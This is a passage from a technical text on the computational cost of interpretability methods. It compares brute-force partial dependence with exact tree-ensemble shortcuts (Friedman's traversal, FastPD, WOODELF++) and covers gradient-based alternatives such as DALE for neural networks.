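The R package *hstats* reduces the number of evaluations in two ways. It samples 500 rows by default, which requires a quarter as many evaluations as 1,000 rows because both the grid and the background data are half as large. It then computes pairwise statistics only for pairs of the features with the strongest overall interactions, and its documentation suggests using about √d of these features. For the 784 pixels of the digit, the single-feature statistics would take 392 million evaluations, or 11 hours. All pairs would take another 89 days, but the pairs among the 28 strongest pixels would take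 only 2.6 hours.

The documentation warns that estimates from so few rows are typically not very robust. *Feature Interaction* recommends repeating the calculation a few times to check that the result is stable, which adds back some of the computation saved. The selection can also miss a pair of features if one of them is not among the strongest.

### How many features fit into a day

Whether a cost is prohibitive depends on the budget. A computer that makes 10,000 predictions a second makes 864 million in a day. With 20 grid points and 1,000 background rows, this is enough for the following numbers of features:

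| Task | One computer | One computer, 50 passes | 100 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot every feature | 43,200 | 864 | 4.3 million |
| Plot every pair | 66 | 9 | 657 |
| Shapley values for one row, using every subset | 19 | 14 | 26 |

The last column assumes that the work divides evenly among the computers, which is realistic because no prediction depends on another. Greenwell and colleagues call the procedure "embarrassingly parallel", and Mehdiyev and colleagues propose running the passes on several graphics processors.

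A hundred computers can plot a hundred times as many single features as one computer in the same time, so these plots are out of reach only for someone without the money or the time. The same hundred computers can cover all pairs among ten times as many features. If the plots must cover all subsets, a hundred computers can handle only about seven more features than one, and adding ten features takes about a thousand times as many computers. No realistic amount of hardware is enough to evaluate every subset directly for an image.

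### Looking at the plots

People also need time to look at the plots. At ten seconds per plot, the 397 features of the fraud data take just over an hour. Their 78,606 pairs take 218 hours, or more than five working weeks, and the pairs of pixels in the digit take 21 working weeks. Friedman wrote that a model with many inputs needs a measure of relevance to reduce the number of variables and combinations to consider, and that even a collection of such plots can seldom describe a model comprehensively.

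His own importance score comes from the splits in the trees, so it requires no predictions and can narrow down the features before the analyst computes any plots. Greenwell and colleagues score a feature by the spread of its partial dependence curve, so the analyst has to compute every curve first. For the 79 features of their house-price data, their score can reduce the number of plots to look at, but not the number of evaluations. They see an advantage in computing every curve, because the analyst then has each feature's curve as well as its score.

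The ICE-based score is safer for deciding which plots to skip because opposite effects don't cancel out in it. A feature that ranks low by that score probably has little effect on the predictions over the grid.

For images, looking at the plots can take longer than computing them. The 784 curves for the digit take 26 minutes to compute and more than two hours to look through, and a curve for one pixel shows little about how the network recognizes a digit.

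## Exact shortcuts for decision-tree ensembles

The k × n count assumes that a program can only get predictions from a model, but with a decision tree it can also read the model's structure. A tree divides the possible inputs into regions, one for each end point, or leaf, and predicts the same number everywhere in a region. A tree of depth six has at most 64 regions. To compute a partial dependence curve, the only data the program needs is the share of rows that meet each region's conditions on features other than the plotted one. It can count these shares once and reuse them at every grid point. For a boosted model or a random forest, the curve is the sum or average of the trees' curves.

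### Friedman's weighted traversal

Friedman described the earliest shortcut of this kind in 2001. It works "without reference to the data itself", because training has already recorded how many rows went each way at every question. For one grid value, the steps are:

1. Start at the top of the tree, the root, with a weight of 1.
2. At a question about the feature of interest, follow the branch that fits the grid value and leave the weight alone.
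3. At a question about any other feature, follow both branches, and multiply the weight on each by the share of training rows that took it.
4. Multiply the value of each leaf reached by its weight, and add up the results.

Suppose a small tree predicts house prices in thousands of dollars. The root asks about floor area, and the 60% of training houses that are small go left to a leaf worth 100. The other 40% go right, where the tree asks whether the house is younger than 20 years. It predicts 300 if so and 200 if not. For the partial dependence on age, the traversal takes both branches at the root and one branch at the question about age:

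PD(10) = 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 300 = 180

PD(30) = 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = 140

With 1,000 background houses, brute force would need 2,000 predictions to get the same two numbers. Those two numbers describe the whole curve, because the tree splits on age only at 20.

### When the weights are wrong

The result is exact here because 60% is the share of small houses among all training rows, and partial dependence averages over all of those rows. Further down a tree, the recorded shares cover only the rows that reached that point. If an earlier question was about the feature of interest, those shares are the wrong weights for computing partial dependence.

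Liu and colleagues prove this with an example. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are each either low or high, and 2,500 rows fall into four groups:

| | x₂ low | x₂ high |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ low | 500 rows, prediction 10 | 250 rows, prediction −5 |
| x₁ high | 250 rows, prediction −5 | 1,500 rows, prediction 10 |

The true partial dependence at low x₁ is the average prediction after setting x₁ to low in all 2,500 rows. Of these, 750 (30%) have a low x₂, so the average is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5.

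If a tree splits on x₁ first and x₂ second, the traversal for low x₁ follows the low branch at the root, where 500 of the 750 rows have a low x₂. It therefore uses weights of two thirds and one third and returns 5. At high x₁ it returns 7.9, but the true value is 5.5. The true curve rises by 6, while the traversal's curve rises by less than 3.

A tree that splits on x₂ first makes exactly the same predictions, but there the traversal applies the correct weights of 30% and 70% at the root and gets both values for x₁ right. It then gets the curve for x₂ wrong. The traversal can therefore produce different curves for two trees that compute the same function. Collecting more rows does not help, because in the tree that splits on x₁ first, the weight converges to two thirds instead of 30%.

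A web tutorial, *Partial Dependence Trees*, shows the same effect in a tree that predicts survival on the Titanic from two yes-or-no features. When the feature for being an adult man is set to no and then yes, brute force gives average predictions of 0.707 and 0.169, while the traversal gives 0.718 and 0.164. For the other feature, whether the passenger travelled first class, the two methods agree exactly. The tutorial concludes that the traversal computes the conditional average, as in an M-plot. That fits the numbers for adult men but not those for class, where the conditional average would also differ from the partial dependence. The traversal conditions on a feature only below a split on that feature.

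One argument for the traversal is that it gives less weight to combinations of feature values that are rare in the data, which make partial dependence hard to trust. How much less depends on the order of the splits, which the training algorithm chose for other reasons, so in an ensemble of hundreds of trees the curve mixes the two kinds of average in unknown proportions.

The traversal's errors can be large. Liu and colleagues trained boosted trees on 96 benchmark data sets, split each model into separate feature effects and interactions, and scored the importance of each. In 33 data sets, the traversal's score for at least one leading effect differed from the exact score by more than 30%. Scores from exact averages over 100 random background rows were that far off in only nine. On census data, exact averaging showed that being of prime working age slightly raised predicted income for husbands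 but not for wives, while the traversal showed no such effect for either.

### What scikit-learn computes

In scikit-learn, the "brute" method is the ordinary k × n procedure and works with any model. The "recursion" method is Friedman's traversal and works with regression trees, random forests for regression, and boosted trees. According to the documentation, the two methods will probably give different results when features are correlated.

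Recursion is the default in scikit-learn wherever the model supports it. According to the reference page for the *partial_dependence* function, recursion averages over the training data even if the user passes in other rows, which then only determine the grid. Someone who wants the curve for a new hospital's patients therefore has to select brute force. For a classifier, recursion also returns the model's raw score instead of a probability. Recursion cannot produce ICE curves, so requesting them switches the software to brute force, which can change the average curve even though the model and the data are the same.

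The R packages *gbm* and *pdp* use the traversal for boosted trees as well, and in *pdp* it is the default.

### FastPD

Liu and colleagues' algorithm, FastPD, keeps the idea of reading the tree but counts the right rows. It relies on rewriting the partial dependence of a single tree as a sum over its leaves. Each leaf that the grid value allows contributes

leaf value × share of background rows whose complement features meet the leaf's conditions.

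The share doesn't depend on the grid value, so FastPD can compute it once. It does so in two phases.

In the augmentation phase, the background rows pass down the tree in labelled lists. The root starts with one list of all the rows, labelled with the empty set. The label says which features' questions that list ignores. At a question about some feature, the following happens:

1. A list whose label contains the feature goes down both branches whole.
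2. Any other list is divided between the branches according to the rows' own values.
3. If the path has not asked about the feature before, FastPD also copies each list, adds the feature to the copy's label, and sends the copy down both branches whole.

Every leaf ends up with a list for each subset of the features on its path, and only the lengths of the lists matter. For the tree that asks about x₁ first, they are:

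| Leaf | Value | No question ignored | x₁ ignored | x₂ ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both low | 10 | 500 | 750 | 750 |
| x₁ low, x₂ high | −5 | 250 | 1,750 | 750 |
| x₁ high, x₂ low | −5 | 250 | 750 | 1,750 |
| both high | 10 | 1,500 | 1,750 | 1,750 |

In the evaluation phase, FastPD goes down the tree for each point it has to evaluate. It follows one branch at questions about the feature of interest and both branches elsewhere, as Friedman's traversal does, but it takes the weights from the lists. Low x₁ leads to the top two leaves in the table, and the column that ignores x₁ gives

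(10 × 750 − 5 × 1,750) / 2,500 = −0.5,

which is exact. The tree that asks about x₂ first has the same four leaves and the same counts, so its curve is the same.

Brute force combines every evaluation point with every background row, so its work grows with n_e × n for n_e evaluation points and n background rows. FastPD processes the background rows once and the evaluation points once, so its work grows with n_e + n. With 8,000 of each, n_e + n is 16,000, while n_e × n is 64 million.

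Liu and colleagues timed brute force and FastPD on a model of 20 trees with seven features, computing the partial dependence on every subset of the features. They used the same rows as the points to evaluate and as the data to average over. Increasing the number of rows from 1,000 to 8,000 raised the brute-force time from 217 seconds to 3.8 hours, a 63-fold increase, and the FastPD time from under 0.2 seconds to 1.3 seconds. The programs were written in different languages, which affects the times more than how they grow with the number of rows.

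### WOODELF++

FastPD's weakness is that a tree that splits on F different features can need up to 2^F of these lists. Wettenstein and colleagues avoid this by handling each path from the root to a leaf separately. A tree of depth six can split on as many as 63 different features, but no path contains more than six. Their algorithm, WOODELF++, extends a method for Shapley values that Nadel and Wettenstein introduced in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025).

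Take one leaf, one background row and one grid value for each feature. Every feature on the path to the leaf falls into one of four cases:

| Grid value meets the leaf's conditions | Row's own value meets them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the feature makes no difference |
| yes | no | the row reaches the leaf only if the feature takes the grid value |
| no | yes | the row reaches the leaf only if the feature keeps its own value |
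| no | no | the row never reaches the leaf |

Together, these results form a short logical statement, such as "the row reaches this leaf if age takes the grid value and area keeps its original value". The program evaluates these statements instead of making predictions. Rows that meet and fail the same conditions share a statement, so the program can count them together.

For a curve with one feature of interest, only two kinds of statement matter. Either changing that feature moves a row into the leaf, which adds the leaf's value to the total, or it moves a row out, which subtracts it. In the example, the average prediction is 7. Setting x₁ to low has these effects:

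| Leaf | Value | Rows that move | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| both low | 10 | 250 in | +2,500 |
| x₁ low, x₂ high | −5 | 1,500 in | −7,500 |
| x₁ high, x₂ low | −5 | 250 out | +1,250 |
| both high | 10 | 1,500 out | −15,000 |

The changes add up to −18,750, or −7.5 per row, and 7 − 7.5 = −0.5.

A single run covers all the features. The program builds a table of k rows, in which row i holds the i-th grid value of every feature. These rows may contain unrealistic combinations of values, but that doesn't matter because only one feature takes its grid value at a time.

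A plot of two features needs every combination of their grid values. With k grid values per feature, the obvious table covering all pairs has k² rows per feature. Wettenstein and colleagues number the features in binary and, for each digit, fill each feature's column with one of two repeating patterns, depending on whether that digit is 0 or 1. Any two features' numbers differ in at least one digit, so the table contains every combination of their grid values. With 397 features and five grid values each, it has 225 rows instead of 9,925.

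### How the work grows

Four more letters are necessary to compare the methods: B is the number of trees, D their depth, L the number of leaves per tree and F the number of different features in a tree. Leaving out constant factors, the work grows as follows:

| Task | Brute force | FastPD | WOODELF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves for all d features | k·d·n·B·D | B·2^D·F·(n + k) | B·L·(n + k·D + 2^D·D) |
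| Plots for all pairs | k²·d²·n·B·D | B·2^D·F²·(n + k²·log d) | B·L·(n + k²·D²·log d + 2^D·D²) + k²·d²·log d |
| Interactions of every order, for n rows | 2^d·n²·B·D | B·2^(D+F)·n | B·L·(n·2^D + 4^D) |

Brute force multiplies k by n, and the other two methods add them. With 472,432 rows and trees of depth six, the terms inside the first WOODELF++ bracket are 472,432 for the rows, 600 for a grid of 100 points and 384 for the logical statements. A finer grid therefore adds almost no computation.

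The bottom row of the table covers computing the interactions among every subset of features, for each row of data. The complexity of brute force is exponential in the number of features in the data, that of FastPD in the number of features in a tree, and that of WOODELF++ in the number of questions on a path.

### Measured times

Wettenstein and colleagues timed the methods on the fraud and network-intrusion data, where brute force had taken about an hour for all single-feature curves at k = 5. Both models had 100 trees of depth six. The times are for an ordinary processor, and an asterisk marks an estimate:

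| Task | Fraud: FastPD | Fraud: WOODELF++ | Intrusion: FastPD | Intrusion: WOODELF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All curves, k = 5 | 99 s | 14.5 s | 520 s | 95.6 s |
| All curves, k = 100 | 99 s | 14.8 s | 519 s | 96.2 s |
| All curves, every threshold | 98 s | 11.8 s | 519 s | 90.3 s |
| All pairs, k = 5 | 130 s | 19 s | 568 s | 95.2 s |
| Interactions of every order | 2.9 million years* | 4.6 min | 20 years* | 35 min |

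For plots, WOODELF++ is five to eight times as fast as FastPD. Both are much faster than brute force, which would take an estimated 35 days on the fraud data for the feature pairs alone. A graphics processor cut WOODELF++'s time for the intrusion curves to about 33 seconds but made little difference on the fraud data. The comparison is fair to FastPD, and perhaps generous, because Wettenstein and colleagues first extended FastPD's software to accept a separate grid and gave it their own compact tables. They also checked WOODELF++ against scikit-learn on 1,000 rows, and no value differed by more than 0.00001.

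The two estimates in years are extrapolations. Wettenstein and colleagues ran FastPD on models with three to nine features, saw the time roughly double with each added feature, and calculated that each operation took 87 nanoseconds. They multiplied this by the number of operations the large models would need. The fraud model's operation count implies that at least one of its trees uses 45 or more different features.

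These estimates matter little to anyone who only wants plots, because no one can plot an interaction among 45 features. FastPD can stop at interactions between two features, as it did in the runs whose times are given in seconds. Even with WOODELF++, storing every interaction value would have taken 125 gigabytes for the fraud data and 481 gigabytes for the intrusion data, so the program kept only averages.

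The times also weaken the case for Friedman's traversal. In scikit-learn, it computed all the fraud curves in 3.3 seconds, about 11 seconds faster than the exact method, but that is a poor reason to accept curves that depend on the order of a tree's splits. On the intrusion data, it took 5.5 seconds and the exact method took 95.6, which is still a short wait for 127 exact curves. Small data sets don't need a shortcut, because brute force is already fast. For 353 diabetes patients and k = 5, it took 0.25 seconds and WOODELF++ took 0.39.

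### Plotting every threshold

A plot with one point per threshold captures the detail that a coarse grid can miss, and the table shows that it takes no longer than a plot with five points. This is partly because the models consider at most 255 thresholds per feature, and because both data sets have many yes-or-no columns, with only one threshold each. On the fraud data, brute force also took about as long with every threshold as with five points.

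The California housing data show the difference better because they have only eight features, all with many distinct values. Going from five grid points to every threshold raised the time from 2.3 to 63 seconds for brute force, but only from 1.7 to 1.9 seconds for WOODELF++. For a tree ensemble of this size, there is now little reason to choose a grid instead of using every threshold.

### What remains exponential

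The running time of all the exact methods still includes the factor 2^D, so deep trees slow them down. On the fraud data, WOODELF++ took 11 seconds to compute the curves at depth six, 31 seconds at depth eight and 142 seconds at depth ten. Over the same depths, the time for the plots of all pairs rose from 13 seconds to more than seven minutes. Boosted models usually have shallow trees, but many random forests have trees grown until the leaves hold only a few rows. At depth 20, a single path can have about a million different patterns of met and failed conditions. Memory can run out before running time becomes a problem, and Liu and colleagues also recommend limiting the depth for that reason.

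ICE plots gain nothing from any of this, because the methods save work by counting rows together and an ICE plot shows them separately.

The shortcuts do not carry over to neural networks either. They require a constant prediction in each region, and a separate condition on each feature so that a program can check a leaf's condition on age apart from its other conditions. A unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of all its inputs, so whether it switches on depends on age and area together. The prediction also varies within each region.

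Liu and colleagues mention a workaround: train a tree ensemble to imitate the network, then apply FastPD to the trees. The curve is then exact for the trees but only approximate for the network. If the trees learn from the network's predictions on real rows, they also get no information about the artificial rows that partial dependence averages over. For instance, trees trained this way to imitate the V-shaped model would miss the extra 10, because that model returns x₁ on every real row.

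## Fewer evaluations for neural networks and other black boxes

The exact shortcuts work only for decision trees. For a neural network, or a model that can only be queried over the internet, the simplest way to save computation is to make fewer predictions. If the network's code is available, gradients are another way, because one calculation gives the slope of the prediction for every feature.

### Fewer rows and grid points

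A random sample of the background rows is usually enough. The Monte Carlo error is SD/√n, so the number of rows for a chosen error is

n = (SD / error)².

A pilot run on about 100 rows gives the standard deviation needed to choose the sample size. In the model that multiplies floor area by the district's price, the four houses' slopes had a mean of 3,000 dollars per square metre and a standard deviation of about 913. Estimating the average slope with a standard error of 5%, or 150 dollars, takes (913/150)² ≈ 37 houses, and a standard error of 1% takes about 930. In the time-use study, using 500 randomly chosen people instead of 9,286 would have cut the evaluations per activity from 603,590 to 32,500.

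The analyst should use the same sampled rows at every grid point, because the shape of an additive model's curve is then exact even with a few rows. If each grid point uses fresh rows, the heights have separate errors, which make a straight line jagged. For example, if house prices have a standard deviation of 60,000 dollars and each point averages 400 houses, the step from one point to the next has a standard error of about 4,200 dollars.

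The formula doesn't apply to a convenient subset, such as the most recent rows. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, prove a limit on how far a partial dependence curve can move when the background data change:

change in PD ≤ 2 × B × distance.

B is the largest size a prediction can have, and the distance is the largest difference in probability that the two data sets give to any group of complement values. Suppose one hospital supplies 30% of all patients but 35% of the subset, and the subset is otherwise representative. The distance is at most 0.05, so a curve of predicted probabilities moves by at most 0.10. (For probabilities, the limit is really 0.05, because they cannot be negative.)

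Fewer grid points save as much as fewer rows, and the loss is easy to estimate for a smooth curve. Joining points that are h apart with straight lines causes an error of at most

h²/8 × (largest second derivative of the curve).

The term 20·(x₂ − 0.5)² in the standard test function has a second derivative of 40 and a range of 5. With 11 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, the grid error is at most 0.05, or 1% of the range. Doubling the number of intervals divides this error by four, while doubling the number of rows divides the sampling error by only about 1.4. Ten or twenty points are therefore enough for a smooth curve, and further computation is better used on more rows. Quantile grids lose some detail in the sparse tails, and the error bound does not cover jumps and spikes.

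### Screening features before plotting

With many features, the analyst can first compute a rough plot for each one, then full plots only for the features that matter. For the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, rough plots with five grid points and 50 rows take 196,000 evaluations. Full plots with 20 grid points and 1,000 rows for the 30 most important pixels take another 600,000. The total is about a twentieth of the 15.7 million evaluations needed for full plots of every pixel.

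A screening score based on the partial dependence curve is close to zero when opposite effects cancel, so the screen would discard x₂ in Goldstein and colleagues' simulation. The ICE-based score of Palar and colleagues avoids this without extra model evaluations, but it still misses features that back each other up. Suppose an alarm model predicts danger if either of two sensors reads high, and both read high in all the background rows. Changing one sensor's reading alone never changes the prediction, so both sensors get a score of zero. Neighbouring pixels often back each other up in the same way.

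Screening on 50 rows also favours features that look important by chance in those rows. Computing the full plots on different rows keeps those chance patterns out of the final curves.

### Dividing a budget between rows and passes

With a network whose uncertainty must be sampled, the analyst has to choose how many stochastic forward passes to run per row. Suppose the budget at one grid value is N = n × T predictions, and every prediction uses its own random draw. Each prediction differs from the overall average for two reasons. The row has unusual complement features (variance σ_between²), and the draw adds noise (variance σ_within²). Averaging over n rows shrinks the row part by n, and averaging over all n × T draws shrinks the noise by nT:

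variance of the average = σ_between²/n + σ_within²/(nT).

Replacing n with N/T gives

(T × σ_between² + σ_within²) / N,

which grows with T. One pass per row is therefore always best for the average. With a budget of 5,000, a standard deviation of 60 minutes between rows and one of 30 minutes within a row, the errors are:

| Passes per row | Rows | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 6.0 minutes |
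| 10 | 500 | 2.7 minutes |
| 2 | 2,500 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.9 minutes |

With one pass per row, an error of 6 minutes takes 125 predictions, a fortieth of the budget. As before, each row should use the same draw along the whole grid. If the data set has only 1,000 rows, the analyst can use each one five times.

The network needs more passes when the plot has to show how uncertain it is about individual rows. Mehdiyev and colleagues' display sorts rows into low, medium and high uncertainty, which takes about 50 passes per row, but it can sort just a sample of the rows. Sampling 400 of 1,000 rows reduces the computation for that part of the plot to 40%, and the estimated share of rows in an uncertainty group has an error of about 2.4 percentage points when that share is 33%.

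A band around the average also needs many passes, but few rows. All rows must share the same draw within a pass (see the section on uncertainty). If the errors of any two rows have a correlation of 0.1, the band is about 4% wider with 100 rows than with an unlimited number, and 17% wider with 25 rows. Fifty passes over 100 rows are therefore a reasonable choice for the band, although they are the worst choice in the table for the average. An analyst who wants both can compute the curve from many rows with one pass each and the band from 100 rows with shared draws.

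### Slopes for every feature from one backward pass

The slope of a prediction with respect to a feature is how fast the prediction changes when that feature moves a little. The obvious way to measure the slopes for all d features is to nudge one feature at a time. *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of the mathematician Yu. E. Nesterov's work, notes that this method, called finite differences, takes d + 1 evaluations and is never exact. A very small nudge magnifies rounding errors, and a larger one gives the average slope across the nudge instead of the slope at the starting point.

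A backward pass gets the exact slopes by reusing intermediate results. Take a tiny network with three inputs:

u = 2a + 3b − c, f = u².

At a = 1, b = 2 and c = 4, the forward calculation gives u = 4 and f = 16. The backward calculation starts at the output, where f changes by 2u = 8 per unit of u near u = 4. Each unit of a changes u by 2, so the slope for a is 8 × 2 = 16. The slopes for b and c are 8 × 3 = 24 and 8 × (−1) = −8. The program computes the 8 once and uses it for all three inputs, and it would do the same for 784 inputs. In a larger network, the forward and backward passes each use every weight in one multiplication.

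Computing the slopes therefore takes a small multiple of the computation for one prediction, whatever the number of features. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the multiple at two to three in typical cases and always below six, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at about four to five. By comparison, finite differences take 785 evaluations for the 784-pixel digit. A backward pass needs more memory, because the program has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass. A model with several outputs needs one backward pass for each output the analyst wants to explain.

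These slopes do not speed up partial dependence much. The slope of a partial dependence curve at a size of 120 square metres is the average slope over rows whose size has been overwritten with 120. The age curve needs rows with age overwritten instead. Each artificial row is built for one feature's curve, so the other d − 1 slopes from its backward pass are of no use. ALE averages slopes at the rows' own values, so one backward pass per row gives the slopes for every feature.

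### Differential ALE

Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou (2022), in *DALE*, turned this into a method called differential accumulated local effects:

1. Run a forward and a backward pass for each real row, and store the slopes in a table with n rows and d columns.
2. For one feature, sort the rows into intervals by their own value of that feature.
3. Average the slopes in each interval and multiply by the interval's width.
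4. Add up the results from left to right, and shift the curve as in ordinary ALE.

Ordinary ALE takes 2 × n × d evaluations to cover all features. With 1,000 rows, that is 1.57 million for the digit, while DALE takes 1,000 backward passes, equivalent to a few thousand evaluations. Steps 2 to 4 use only the stored table, so redrawing the curves with different intervals takes almost no computation.

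Gkolemis and colleagues measured the time on bike-hire data with a neural network of 711,681 parameters:

| Features plotted | ALE | DALE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 seconds | 1.17 seconds |
| 5 | 4.64 seconds | 1.27 seconds |
| 11 | 10.9 seconds | 1.39 seconds |

ALE is faster than DALE for a single feature, but DALE is almost eight times as fast for all eleven. DALE's advantage was larger on artificial data with 100,000 rows and a network of six layers with 1,024 units each. ALE took almost a minute for 20 features, three minutes for 50 and 15 minutes for 100, while DALE took a few seconds each time. According to the formula, ALE should take twice as long for 100 features as for 50, but it took about five times as long.

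DALE also avoids extrapolation, because it never changes a row. In the earlier example of two nearly identical features, ALE with 20 intervals rose by 81 instead of 1. The slopes at the real rows are all 1, so DALE is correct with any number of intervals. Gkolemis and colleagues saw a milder version of ALE's error in the bike-hire data, where they took the curves with 200 intervals for the hour of the day as the truth. With 25 intervals, ALE's squared error was 79% of the curve's variance and DALE's was 3%.

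The slopes also provide an error estimate without new predictions. If interval q has n_q rows whose slopes have standard deviation s_q, and all intervals have width w, then

variance of the curve = w² × (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ + …),

where the sum runs over the intervals up to that point. With ten intervals of width 0.1, 100 rows in each and a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 0.02 after the first interval and 0.063 after the tenth. It covers only the choice of rows. Retraining the network would add more variation.

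A Bayesian neural network has a distribution of plausible weights, so each posterior sample gives different slopes. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues prove in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) that, for common networks, the average of these slopes equals the slope of the average prediction almost everywhere. A program can therefore process one sampled network at a time without keeping them all in memory. It also follows that, for a fixed number of backward passes, using many rows with one posterior sample each gives the most accurate average slope, as it does for predictions.

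### What slopes at observed rows miss

A slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a row, so DALE misses jumps in the prediction. In the earlier example, where the model adds 60,000 dollars for houses between 110 and 130 square metres, the slope for area is the same at every house, so the DALE curve is a straight line. ALE would show the jumps because it compares predictions on either side of them. For a decision tree, the DALE curve would be flat.

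Steep but smooth changes cause a similar problem if few rows lie on them. A classifier's predicted probability hardly changes with the inputs once it is close to 0 or 1 (saturation). If some patients have a blood value near 2 and the others near 8, and the network switches from low to high risk around 5, all the slopes may be close to zero. The DALE curve would then be nearly flat, although the two groups have very different predictions.

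Gkolemis and colleagues prove that DALE is right on average if the model is linear in the feature within each interval. Otherwise, DALE's estimate depends on where the rows lie in the interval. For f = x² on a single interval from 0 to 1, the true change is 1. If all the rows lie at 0.9, DALE gives the average slope there, 1.8, while ALE gives 1.

Yes-or-no features are a common example of this. If a feature records whether a house is detached as 0 or 1, the network still has a slope with respect to it, even though no house has a value in between. If the network computes x², the slope is 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, but the actual difference between the two predictions is 1. Predicting with both values gives the exact difference and takes only two evaluations per row.

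Nor can slopes at real rows show how the model behaves away from the data, such as the extra 10 in the V-shaped example.

### Partial dependence during training

The number of evaluations matters even more for the training penalty of Claes and colleagues, because every update of the network's weights requires a new estimate of its partial dependence. For a pair of features, they use a grid of 25 × 25 = 625 points. With 300 training rows, an estimate that uses every row and grid point would take 187,500 predictions per update.

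They use small random batches of grid points instead. A batch of 16, the size they use for ordinary training rows, brings the count down to 4,800. They also note that using a random subset of the rows would keep the estimate unbiased and shorten training. With 50 of the 300 rows, the count would be 800. Training is still slower than without a penalty, but they don't consider this a serious problem for the small data sets they have in mind.

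Estimating the partial dependence from a subset of rows makes the penalty too large on average, even when the estimate itself is unbiased. The penalty is the square of the gap between the partial dependence and the known form, and noise in the estimate raises that square by about SD²/n, where SD is the standard deviation of the predictions between rows and n is the subset size. With an SD of 5 and a subset of 50 rows, the excess is about 0.4 to 0.5. Training can reduce the excess by making all rows' predictions more alike, which weakens the effects of the complement features. Estimating the gap from two separate subsets and multiplying the results would remove the excess, because their errors are independent.

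The gain can be worth the computation when data are scarce. Claes and colleagues predicted the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients, using a penalty to push the partial dependence on age toward a logarithmic curve. With 25 to 100 training rows, the penalty reduced the errors, most clearly with the fewest rows. When the training data contained only concrete up to 15 days old and the test data only older concrete, ordinary networks did much worse, but networks with a penalty on an evenly spaced grid over all ages stayed close to their usual accuracy. The artificial rows that make partial dependence risky to interpret are useful here, because the penalty constrains the network's average prediction for them. But the assumed form has to be roughly right. With a square root instead of a logarithm, the penalty no longer helped within the usual range of ages, though it still helped beyond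 it.

### Pixels, words and groups

A partial dependence plot of a single pixel or word would often be useless even if it took no computation. The plot assumes that a feature means the same thing in every row of the data. An age column meets this assumption, but the pixel in row 100 and column 80 may show an ear in one photograph and the sky in the next. The fifth word of a text has no fixed meaning either. Changing a single pixel rarely changes the prediction, because its neighbours still show the same object. In text, the effect of a word can depend on the one before it, as with "bad" in "not bad".

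One way to reduce the number of evaluations is to vary groups of inputs together. Dividing a 28 × 28 digit into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels leaves 49 groups instead of 784 features and cuts the evaluations to a sixteenth. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 196 blocks of 16 × 16 pixels instead of 150,528 features. Antorán Cabiscol (2019), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, says the simplest way to keep an explanation short enough for people, who can consider only about seven things at once, is to group inputs with similar meanings, such as adjacent pixels.

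A block has 16 or more values, so the analyst has to choose a path for it. A common choice is to blend the block gradually into a reference, such as black:

curve(t) = f(t × block + (1 − t) × reference, rest of the image), for t from 0 to 1.

This approach assumes that the pixels in a block belong together, which fails if the block's edge cuts through an eye. It also assumes that the reference is a sensible stand-in for "nothing there". Black is natural for a digit on a black background, but Antorán Cabiscol notes that photographs and language may have no good reference. In his example, a classifier labels a picture as a panda, but putting a black square on the picture changes the label to gibbon. An explanation that blends pixels into black therefore rates that square as very important, even though the label may have changed only because the training photographs had no black squares in them.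 To avoid this, researchers have replaced the missing part with what its surroundings suggest, either by averaging over likely pixel values or by using a generative model, which creates realistic data. The result then depends on that model as well.

### Moving along latent dimensions

A generative model can also provide better axes. A variational autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent dimensions, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. An ICE curve along one latent dimension takes four steps:

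1. Encode the image.
2. Set one latent number to a grid value and leave the others alone.
3. Decode the list into a new image.
4. Run the classifier on that image, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other grid values.

Averaging over many images gives a partial dependence curve. With 20 latent dimensions, 20 grid points and 1,000 images, this takes 400,000 evaluations each of the classifier and the decoder. Using the digit's pixels instead would take 15.7 million evaluations of the classifier. Moving along a latent dimension changes many pixels together, perhaps rotating the digit or thickening its strokes, so the images stay much more realistic than when a single pixel is changed.

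The curve then describes the classifier and the decoder combined. If the decoder smooths out a smudge that confused the classifier, the prediction changes before the analyst changes any latent value. The analyst can check for this with two evaluations, by comparing the classifier's predictions for an original image and its decoded copy. Latent dimensions have no labels, so someone has to look at the decoded images and decide what each one represents, and a single dimension may mix, for example, rotation with width. The decoder can only show variations that its training images contained.

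### Which features make a model uncertain

Gradients also provide a way to study a network's uncertainty with less computation than running 50 passes for every changed row. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018) compute the slope of the uncertainty with respect to each feature. They average the absolute values over the test rows so that positive and negative slopes don't cancel.

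They do this separately for two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right weights, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome that remains no matter how much data there is. Their networks have an extra random input that stands for unmeasured influences. For each test row, they draw 200 sets of weights and 200 values of the extra input for each set, which makes 40,000 passes. They get the epistemic part by averaging over the extra input, then taking the standard deviation over the sets of weights. The aleatoric part comes from the variance over the extra input, averaged over the sets of weights.

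At 10,000 evaluations a second, and with a gradient taking two to five times as long as an evaluation, one test row takes 8 to 20 seconds, regardless of the number of features. A network without the extra input would need only the 200 draws of the weights.

Depeweg and colleagues checked the method on 500 artificial rows from

y = 7·sin(x₁) + 3·|cos(x₂/2)| × noise,

where x₁ determines the shape and x₂ the amount of noise. The method attributed the epistemic uncertainty to x₁ and the aleatoric uncertainty to x₂, as it should. In data on a ship's gas turbine, two features, the temperature and pressure of the air at the inlet, had the same value in every row. They hardly affected the prediction, but the epistemic uncertainty was very sensitive to them. This is useful, since the network has never seen any other value and should be unsure about one. A plot of the predictions might show nothing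 unusual.

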